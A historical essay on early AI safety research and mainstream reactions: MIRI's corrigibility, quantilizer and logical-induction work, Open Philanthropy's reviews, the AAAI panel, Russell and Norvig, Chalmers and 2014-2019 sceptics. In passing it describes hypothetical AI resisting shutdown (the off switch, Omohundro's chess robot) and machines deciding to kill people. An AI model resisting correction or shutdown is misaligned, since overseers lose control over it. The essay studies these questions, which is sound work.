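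Soares and Fallenstein called utility indifference a partial solution. Yudkowsky was harsher about Armstrong's original version, writing that it had "completely failed to work", but in an email that Soares later published, he still counted it as a lot of progress. Before Armstrong, people had joked that it might be dangerous to hold the off switch of a superintelligence. Afterwards, a student could look at a specific formula, see why it fails and try to do better. The word "corrigibility" caught on well beyond MIRI, although the problem it describes remained open.

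### Picking from the top one per cent

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on "quantilizers" deals with a different risk, that an AI will look for the single best way to reach a badly chosen goal. Such a search may well find a catastrophic plan that no human would have thought of.

A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a human employee might take if given the same task. It ranks them by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random, with common actions still more likely than rare ones. With $q = 0.01$, it behaves roughly like an employee on their best day in a hundred.

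The advantage is that one can limit the harm without knowing which actions are harmful. If an ordinary employee would take action $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability $\gamma(a)/q$ if the action is in the top fraction, and never takes it otherwise. So no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)$ is the harm that an action does, and it is never negative, then

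$$\text{expected harm from the quantilizer} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The sum is the expected harm from the employee, and with $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times as large. If ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer will cause one at most one time in 10,000. This holds even if the goal is so badly chosen that every disastrous action ranks near the top.

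That guarantee may be too weak. If one ordinary action in a hundred causes a disaster, the limit is 100%, which is no protection. A quantilizer that makes 10,000 decisions a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, will cause one a day on average. Choosing a smaller $q$ makes the quantilizer better at its task but weakens the guarantee. Somebody also has to supply the collection of safe, ordinary actions, which may be difficult for a task that no human has done.

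This result is the closest of the five to current practice. Engineers often get a better answer from a language model by generating, say, 100 answers and keeping the one that scores highest. This procedure makes any given answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a single attempt, so the limit on harm is the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

### Betting on the digits of pi

MIRI's researchers were proudest of a result about uncertainty in mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein introduced the problem with a box that contains a complicated contraption. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory can handle uncertainty about which contraption is in the box, but it assumes that anyone who knows the contraption also knows where the ball will come out, however long that would take to calculate. Real reasoners, human or machine, often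 know all the relevant facts but haven't had time to work out the consequences.

The digits of pi raise the same problem. Nobody has calculated the digit in position $10^{100}$, so a sensible person would give the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory gives it a probability of either 0 or 1, because arithmetic determines the digit.

In "Logical Induction", which MIRI released in September 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described a reasoner as a kind of stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Every day a theorem-prover announces more results, and traders, which are computer programs, buy or sell shares based on the prices.

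Garrabrant and colleagues called the reasoner a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit it. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The market can be wrong on some days, as long as it doesn't forever repeat a mistake that a fast program can find.

This condition has many consequences. Suppose the market kept pricing shares in "this digit is 7" at 20 cents, for one uncalculated digit of pi after another. A simple program could sell a share every time. It would collect 20 cents per share and pay out \$1 about one time in ten, so it would gain 10 cents a share on average, without end. The price must therefore fall towards 10 cents, assuming the digits look random to every fast program. This doesn't require anyone to prove that a tenth of pi's digits are sevens. Once somebody calculates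 a particular digit, the price of its share moves to \$1 or zero.

The market's prices also come to follow logical rules. A digit has exactly one of ten values, so exactly one of the ten shares will pay out. If their prices add up to \$1.10, a trader can sell one of each and be sure of a 10-cent profit. Two earlier MIRI papers had given separate methods for following logical rules and for learning patterns such as the frequency of digits. Their simplest versions didn't work together, but logical induction did both. A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future prices, which gives a probabilistic answer to part of Parent's problem with Successor.

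Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can run such a market. Roughly, it gives every possible trader a small budget and looks for prices at which the traders together can't make money. The program is far too slow for practical use. When an outside reviewer complained about the running time of one of the earlier methods, Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing theories of ideal reasoning couldn't run on any computer, so even a very slow program was progress. Logical induction's guarantees also apply only in the long run, so its price for any particular digit could be absurd for a million years. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had already raised this objection to an earlier paper, wanting to know whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably or not".

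### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy had to decide whether work like this deserved money. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for newer staff, and got five:

- a paper on getting proof-checking software to reason about itself, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar
- an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors"
- "Inductive Coherence", on probabilities that respect logical rules
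- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", on learning patterns when the answers arrive late
- logical induction itself, which MIRI had not yet written up

The review excluded older papers, partly because Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, might have worked on them. It therefore left out most of the results described above.

Technical advisers Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei reviewed the papers. Open Philanthropy also hired eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. They didn't see the logical induction result because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research mattered.

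Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception, since its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared all the work it had reviewed, taken together, to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and added that a supervised student would have done substantially more.

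Some individual comments were sharper. One outsider, who admitted not reading the papers very carefully, wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another found gaps in the main proof of "Asymptotic Convergence" and thought fixing them would take considerable effort. Taylor published clarifications. A third wrote that the same paper added very little to what was already known, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review.

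More importantly, most of the advisers didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the solutions were especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. A popular learning algorithm tends to overestimate how good its situation is, and one adviser cited the correction researchers had found for real systems as an example of better research. Soares thought such work valuable but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's approach.

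MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Soares had sent Open Philanthropy his predictions beforehand. For "Inductive Coherence", he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would answer "meh", with 20% each for good and bad. He expected the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar to do worse, with a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it did best. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect, and the reviewer who found the gaps came close to doing so.

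MIRI's main defence was that the reviewers had seen only parts of an argument. Soares didn't find "Inductive Coherence" or "Asymptotic Convergence" very compelling separately either, but he valued them because the conflict between them had led to logical induction. Yudkowsky argued that useful safety ideas would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but if good and bad research both leave reviewers unimpressed, their reviews can't help a donor tell them apart. Open Philanthropy knew about this problem when it used the reviews, but it had no better method.

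Soares agreed with one adviser that people probably wouldn't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and thought the real disagreement was about two other points. He was much more pessimistic about making such systems safe without understanding the principles of their reasoning. He also thought basic research could change which kind of powerful AI people built first, a shift perhaps as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning. None of the papers under review could show whether he was right about either point.

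Open Philanthropy decided not to give MIRI enough to expand as fast as it could, and instead gave a third of that amount per year. It made the grant more because of MIRI's history and unusual outlook than because of its papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving machines the right values as early as 2001, when very few others did. Open Philanthropy also thought it useful to have some researchers who expected standard approaches to fail. But it complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it.

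### A better review

By this time MIRI was trying to bring its work closer to machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second research agenda in July 2016 and promised it about half of the researchers' time. Its lead author, Taylor, was the only staff member whom Open Philanthropy credited with hands-on machine-learning experience. Taylor (2016) and her co-authors listed eight research areas, many of which already interested machine-learning researchers. Some concerned how to give a learning system the right goal, and others how to limit the damage if the goal was slightly wrong. Open Philanthropy didn't review this agenda because MIRI had hardly started on it.

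Open Philanthropy changed its mind about MIRI because of logical induction, which came from the older agenda. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI a much larger grant, sooner than planned, after receiving a very positive review of that work from a machine-learning researcher it did not name. It described the reviewer as interested in AI safety and said they had a reputation in the field as an outstanding researcher and had impressed at least one of its close advisers. It had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

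This was one person's opinion of one paper, and most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained unconvinced. On balance, their arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That can be enough for a donor willing to fund work that is unlikely to succeed. Open Philanthropy was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, since it had by then made several other grants in the field.

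### Private results and slow progress

According to MIRI's history, its leaders became more worried in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they began to explore new, engineering-heavy approaches alongside the mathematics. This was awkward for the original agenda, because Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought it least likely to help if AI arrived soon through deep learning. Soares and Fallenstein, by contrast, had expected the theory to help whether such machines arrived in ten years or in a hundred.

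In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default, publishing a result only if its researchers had specifically decided to. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives fear of misuse as the reason. The Singularity Institute had worried about misuse years earlier but had not made secrecy the default.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI under the policy, invited questions from members of the effective altruism movement in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He could say only that his work involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs, and he warned that he would be unable to answer many questions about it.

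The policy may have kept dangerous ideas from careless developers, though outsiders can't check whether there were any such ideas. It also made MIRI much harder to evaluate, soon after MIRI had received its best review, for a published paper. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had written that it would probably want a stronger and more easily assessed case for the research within a few years. Private research could hardly provide that, but the grants continued.

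MIRI still published some of its mathematics. In the 2018 series "Embedded Agency", Abram Demski and Garrabrant described the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Most textbook theories put the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. A real robot is made of the same stuff as everything around it, can't hold a complete model of a world that includes the robot, and may damage its own mind by accident. The 2014 agenda had already listed several of these problems, and the series explained them better than it solved them. In 2021 Garrabrant published "Finite Factored Sets", a new mathematical approach to working out what causes what.

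By 2020 MIRI's leaders had become pessimistic about whether their own research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. MIRI now describes its next step as a major pivot to "chasing what scraps of hope remained". Over the next two years it published explanations of why it thought the situation was so bad, along with dialogues between its staff and other alignment researchers. Because MIRI had kept most of its engineering work private, outsiders had little way to tell whether the work had failed because the ideas were bad, because MIRI lacked the people to carry them out, or because the problem was as hard as Yudkowsky had always said.

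## How did AI researchers respond before 2014?

Most AI researchers did not respond. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a field that had always aimed for human-level or superhuman AI, but whose members gave little or no thought to what would happen if they reached it. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which came to no firm conclusion. By the third edition many people had begun to worry, but Russell remembers them as mostly outsiders. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) likewise wrote in *The Singularity* that the discussion had largely taken place on internet forums, in popular media and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. In a footnote he listed the academic exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson, Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent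 machines in 1999 and 2000.

A researcher who never mentions an argument may have rejected it or may never have heard it, so the best evidence comes from the few occasions when somebody asked researchers what they thought.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said the society would have had to make some kind of statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati". He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, some Christians' belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

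AAAI asked the panel to consider Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and to separate "the myths and potential realities" in people's anxieties about them. The 25 members, counting the two chairs, included Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and other leading researchers. None came from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

The members worked in three groups, by email and phone, for several months. Most of them then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) admitted that they had chosen the site partly for its symbolism but warned against taking the comparison far. The biologists had met during a moratorium, because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly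 called their own progress "somewhat disappointing".

David McAllester, who ran a computer science institute in Chicago, led the group on control. The report recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. But the members agreed that it would be valuable to study how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and find out how likely it was.

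The other two groups dealt with nearer-term problems. One, led by Milind Tambe, considered privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, and criminals who might build malware that learns about its victims. The other, led by David Waltz, asked who would be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and what might happen when machines show feelings they don't have. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had gone into the meeting believing Kurzweil's predictions were far off, and that it had made him want to speak up about the vast amounts of data collected on people's personal lives.

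In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote of "sharing the rationale" for the scientists' comfort without saying what the rationale was. They described fears about intelligent machines as "fueled by popular novels and movies" and didn't discuss Omohundro's argument about AI drives, published the year before.

The members also agreed less than the summary suggests. In Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that McAllester thought computers might outthink people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. McAllester expected a "chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. Fortnow disagreed because he thought human reasoning goes beyond anything a computer can do.

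A reader of the interim report later emailed McAllester, who chaired the group on control, to ask whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale. McAllester didn't give one. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of a chain reaction (an intelligence explosion) in the next few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." Horvitz told an interviewer that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to take over the world was like expecting a kite to turn into a 747, but he admitted to mixed feelings about the singularity.

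No final report seems to have appeared. Horvitz and Selman (2012) still called the document *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when they reprinted it in a book three years later.

About five years after the panel, in slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside the field, and the panellists had found them "too alarmist" and perhaps over-hyped. He thought a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of work. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that relied on something else to supply information about their surroundings. Selman described even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, as driving around "blind". He also mentioned the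 success of deep learning, which many researchers hadn't expected, and unprecedented commercial interest in the field. He didn't list anything written by the Singularity Institute or FHI among the reasons.

Horvitz later started a study of AI at Stanford, planned to run for a hundred years. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, included loss of control among its topics and argued that researchers should address people's anxieties "even if they are unwarranted". He still expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would probably be the bigger problem. AAAI itself later paid the subject more attention. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), AGI was one of the 17 topics in the society's 2025 report, and the first that its contributors discussed in a series of video panels.

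### Three and a half pages in a textbook

While the panel was advising reassurance, Russell and Norvig were preparing the third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which came out around the end of 2009. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes long passages from its section on ethics and risks. Russell and Norvig gave a paragraph or two each to five worries, such as unemployment and the loss of accountability, and then three and a half pages to the possibility that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

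They saw three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software. It might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack. It might have the wrong utility function. For example, a machine told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Finally, learning might lead the system to behave in ways that nobody intended. They considered this the most serious danger.

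In the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro with approval and explained why it is hard to decide whether a machine's morals should be able to change. A machine with fixed morals would preserve the prejudices of the time when it was built. But a machine that could revise its morals might notice that people feel free to kill insects partly because insect brains are so primitive, and conclude that it may kill people for the same reason.

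The LessWrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* noted that the textbook also mentioned AGI as a subfield with its own conference and journal, and called Friendly AI "also a concern". People could discuss superhuman machines at the AGI conferences without embarrassment. But the conferences were small and attracted people who already took general intelligence seriously, so a good reception there was weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

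The passage shows that a mainstream researcher could publish these arguments without hurting his standing, though it doesn't show that many others accepted them. Russell says he only became convinced by 2013 that the question belonged in the mainstream. That August he chaired a panel called "What If We Succeed?" at one of the largest AI conferences, in Beijing. The speakers included Anders Sandberg of FHI, Thrun, the former AAAI president Henry Kautz and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. The panel took place on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, and the speakers wondered whether the audience would go sightseeing instead. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, reported that the hall was full, so many researchers were evidently curious about the subject, even if few wrote about it. The speakers argued about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence, and Thrun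 was extremely optimistic.

### Chalmers and his critics

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009 and developed the talk into a long paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He broke the argument into premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected:

1. There will be AI of at least human level within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
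3. Within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes that nothing such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest gets in the way. Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

The step to vastly superhuman AI depends on how much each generation improves on the one before. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. But suppose that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Then the total increase is

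$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

and intelligence never rises by more than about 21%, however many generations there are. Chalmers took this possibility seriously. He expected the gains to hold up, though, because small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they can design. Turing could design a computer, and the average person couldn't.

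The journal published 26 commentaries on the paper. In a reply also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted eight AI researchers among the commentators. By his classification, three of them (Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ray Kurzweil) thought an intelligence explosion likely, and three more were sympathetic. Drew McDermott and Igor Aleksander were firmly sceptical. This was a much warmer reception than the AAAI panel gave the idea, but the commentators may not have been representative, since people who dismiss a subject seldom write journal articles about it.

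McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements may approach a limit, as in the sum above. Chalmers answered that he had defined each improvement as being at least a certain size, so the objection didn't affect the logic of his argument. He accepted that critics could still raise the important doubt, which is whether machines would keep improving by that much. Aleksander argued that people can't design a mind greater than their own without completely understanding themselves. Chalmers replied that machine learning or artificial evolution might produce one in a different way.

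McDermott also thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more urgent. Chalmers saw no need to choose among these risks. He wrote that at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about a singularity if there was even a 1% chance of one in the next century. At the time, perhaps a dozen people were doing so for a living.

### Kruel's emails

Gyrodiot (2020) records in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* that from 2011 to 2013 Alexander Kruel emailed researchers a list of questions about AI risk and posted the replies on LessWrong. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists several prominent AI researchers among the participants, including Nils Nilsson, Hector Levesque and Alan Bundy.

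One set of replies is typical of the scepticism he met. Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories gave even odds of human-level AI by 2052 and a chance of less than 1% that badly made AI would cause human extinction, but called his answers wild guesses. Tim Finin of the University of Maryland thought it would take a hundred years to reach even odds of human-level AI, and put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. Pat Hayes rejected the idea that intelligence has a "human level" and put the chance of extinction at zero, writing that "the whole idea is ludicrous".

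Hayes argued that a machine would have no feelings about people, friendly or hostile, unless somebody built them in. He pictured a superintelligent machine as an unworldly scientist who answers questions and has no ambitions. This is a good reply to stories about robot rebellions, but it doesn't address Omohundro's chess robot, which would resist shutdown without any feelings about people.

Kruel also included eleven anonymous researchers who had declined to answer or didn't want their names published. One said he was "a roboticist and not a futurist". Another worked for a company that didn't allow such interviews, and a third might have been more forthcoming "in private in a bar". Only a few gave an argument. One said that many humans had worked on AI for a long time without creating even one artificial human, so a human-level AI might do no better at improving itself.

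Kruel's interviews can't show how common each opinion was, because he chose whom to write to and defined badly done AI as self-modifying AGI that is "not provably non-dangerous", which was how the Singularity Institute saw the problem. Other researchers ran more systematic polls in 2012 and 2013.

### Why was there so little interest?

Better credentials might have got the Singularity Institute's warnings heard, but probably wouldn't have changed many minds. Selman's remark that the warnings came from outside AI suggests that credentials mattered. Yudkowsky had no degree and the institute had published few refereed papers, so it was easy to leave its staff off a panel. But Good was an eminent academic, and Chalmers notes that Good's article on the intelligence explosion was largely unappreciated too.

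The evidence about science fiction is more direct, because the sceptics kept bringing it up themselves. Horvitz and Selman's report repeatedly groups futurists with science-fiction writers, and one of Kruel's anonymous researchers wanted to leave speculation about AI's impact to novelists. After Chalmers gave his talk in New York, a blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009) said his problem was reading too much science fiction, even though Chalmers was a well-known philosopher with an explicit argument. Transhumanism made things worse, since some of the people who talked most about superintelligence also hoped it would let them live forever. These associations don't make the argument wrong, but busy people may have used them to decide whether to read it.

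AI researchers had also made promises before that they failed to keep. Those who had lived through the collapse of expert systems had good reason to distrust predictions of human-level machines, whether made as promises or as warnings. They also had a motive to reassure the public, because alarm could hurt their work. Horvitz worried in 2014 that premature anxiety might slow down or shut down important research. That motive doesn't mean they were insincere, because progress really had been slow.

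Even a researcher who accepted the whole argument would have had no dangerous system to study and no experiment to run. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he wasn't concerned about whether AI would be friendly, because making a system friendly would be easy compared with building a reasonably intelligent one. The AAAI panel's recommendations fit this explanation well. The members doubted that people would lose control of machines, but they readily supported work on verification, privacy and intrusion detection, for which computer scientists already had methods.

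Slow progress and the lack of a workable problem best explain the timing of researchers' response. By the time Selman gave his talk, Yudkowsky still had no degree and superintelligence still sounded like science fiction, but machines had begun to recognise their surroundings. Selman's account is only one insider's view, and FHI was courting AI researchers in the same few years, so better technology may not be the only cause.

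## Why did leading AI researchers reject the worry between 2014 and 2019?

In 2014 and 2015 reporters began asking AI researchers whether their work might wipe out humanity. Elon Musk had called AI "more dangerous than nukes", and Stephen Hawking had warned that it could "spell the end of the human race". The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes both in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, and adds that most AI experts were not seriously worried. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also came out in 2014, and by December the media were "buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Bill Gates soon said he was concerned too.

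Researchers who had ignored the Singularity Institute for years found it harder to ignore Hawking. Journalists also noticed that the famous people who were worried were not AI researchers. Popular Science ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better", one of several such articles that the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) collected in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

Some researchers had reasons to dislike the publicity, whatever they thought of the argument. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Alarming claims about AI can do as much damage as boastful ones, because both lead people to expect machines far more capable than the real ones, and disappointed funders may cut budgets.

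The critics also had different arguments. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni thought the danger was too distant, LeCun thought machines would have no reason to seek power, and François Chollet thought an intelligence explosion was impossible. Kate Crawford objected that the subject drew attention away from people AI was already harming.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview with Splinter, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said that in hundreds of years people on Mars might be dying of pollution, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

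Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far away. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. Ng concluded that people must learn by a very different method, and that nobody would build human-level AI without significantly different algorithms. If he was right, researchers trying to make human-level AI safe in 2015 were working on a system whose basic design nobody knew.

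Ng did see job losses from AI as a problem that needed work. At a conference covered in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he predicted that these losses would start within a couple of years and suggested paying displaced workers to study. He didn't mind other people setting up committees on killer robots, but he didn't want to join one.

Readers of LessWrong discussed the interview in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One pointed out that it mixed up three questions: whether machines will turn evil as they do in films, whether the danger is close, and whether high intelligence is compatible with any goal. Ng had answered the first two, but Bostrom's argument depended mainly on the third. Another reader thought Ng's remark about productivity was accurate even for someone who had looked into the subject. That point is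 fair, since in 2016 most of Open Philanthropy's advisers, who knew MIRI's work much better than Ng did, doubted that its mathematics would be crucial for making AI safe.

Russell (2019), who had raised the problem in his textbook, replied to the Mars comparison in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He argued that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and universities were spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He compared their work to planning to send everybody to Mars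 without considering what they would breathe.

Russell's reply is effective against the claim that a distant danger can wait, but weaker against the claim that nobody could do anything useful yet. Engineers who want to deflect an asteroid know what an asteroid is and how rockets work. Ng's complaint was that AI researchers knew nothing comparable about a superintelligent machine. Only examples of useful research could answer him, and in 2015 there were few that a machine-learning researcher would have recognised as useful.

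### Beyond the foreseeable horizon

In 2016, Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported in MIT Technology Review on his poll of leading AI researchers. Most expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, if it came at all (figures in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*). He called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat.

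Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to consider over 50 or 100 years but not urgent, since AI systems at the time routinely failed a science test for thirteen-year-olds. A LessWrong post about an earlier article of his, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, mentions that he co-wrote a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, though it didn't concern AGI.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that the poll had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni then used his answer as evidence that he wasn't worried. Bostrom had written that his argument did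 not depend on a breakthrough being close, and he thought the experts in his own surveys expected human-level AI too soon. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

They warned against trusting experts who say that something will never happen. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens, and the history of AI includes at least as many experts who were too optimistic.

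Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed that data was needed and that the media had badly misrepresented Bostrom. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Etzioni still had to explain why people would notice in time when the danger came closer. He did so in a later article, which a member of the Effective Altruism Forum summarised in *New article from Oren Etzioni*. He listed some "canaries" for AI, warning signs named after the birds that miners once took underground because they would collapse before gas harmed people. These included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that work out for themselves what they need to learn. He excluded passing the full Turing test because by then it would be too late.

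Yudkowsky had already argued against relying on such signs. In an October 2017 essay, quoted in the MetaFilter thread *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he wrote that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists in the field. A MetaFilter reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, since people had been calling it ten years away for longer than he had been alive. Both are right about the past, which suggests that researchers can misjudge how far away a technology is in either direction. This weakens Etzioni's time horizon more than his canaries, because people can observe a working AI doctor without forecasting anything.

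Etzioni also complained that predictions of doom leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg said much the same in a public quarrel with Musk. Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He noted that in the two decades to 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl, so people who want the benefits of a technology have good reason to worry about accidents.

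### The Stanford report

In 2016 the scientific panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, which Horvitz had started, published its first major report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030". The report dismissed the scenario in one sentence, which Russell quotes: there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

Russell was astonished. He thought serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, and he compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure. He found no argument or evidence for the claim in the report. He blamed "tribalism": researchers felt that outsiders were attacking their field, and defended it by saying it would never achieve its own goal.

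The sentence is less clear than Russell suggests. It opens with a reference to the movies, and someone can doubt that there will ever be a "race" of robots while expecting very capable software. It is also hedged with "probably". But the panel was speaking to the public on behalf of a project that had included loss of control among its topics, so readers would naturally have taken the sentence as a verdict on Bostrom's worry. The panel had some support among researchers, a quarter of whom said in Etzioni's poll that year that superintelligence would never come.

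### Horns, elephants and coffee

LeCun's main objection was that machines would have no desire for power. He developed it with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from violent primates among whom clever individuals rose to the top. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, they wrote, and it doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Animals get their survival instinct from natural selection, so they expected that an AI, which has not evolved, would lack that instinct and serve whatever goals people set for it.

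LeCun and Zador supported this with examples from other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight. LeCun and Zador suspected that testosterone has more to do with dominance than intelligence does. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, made a related point from the history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), he argued that equating intelligence with dominance encourages fear of superintelligence.

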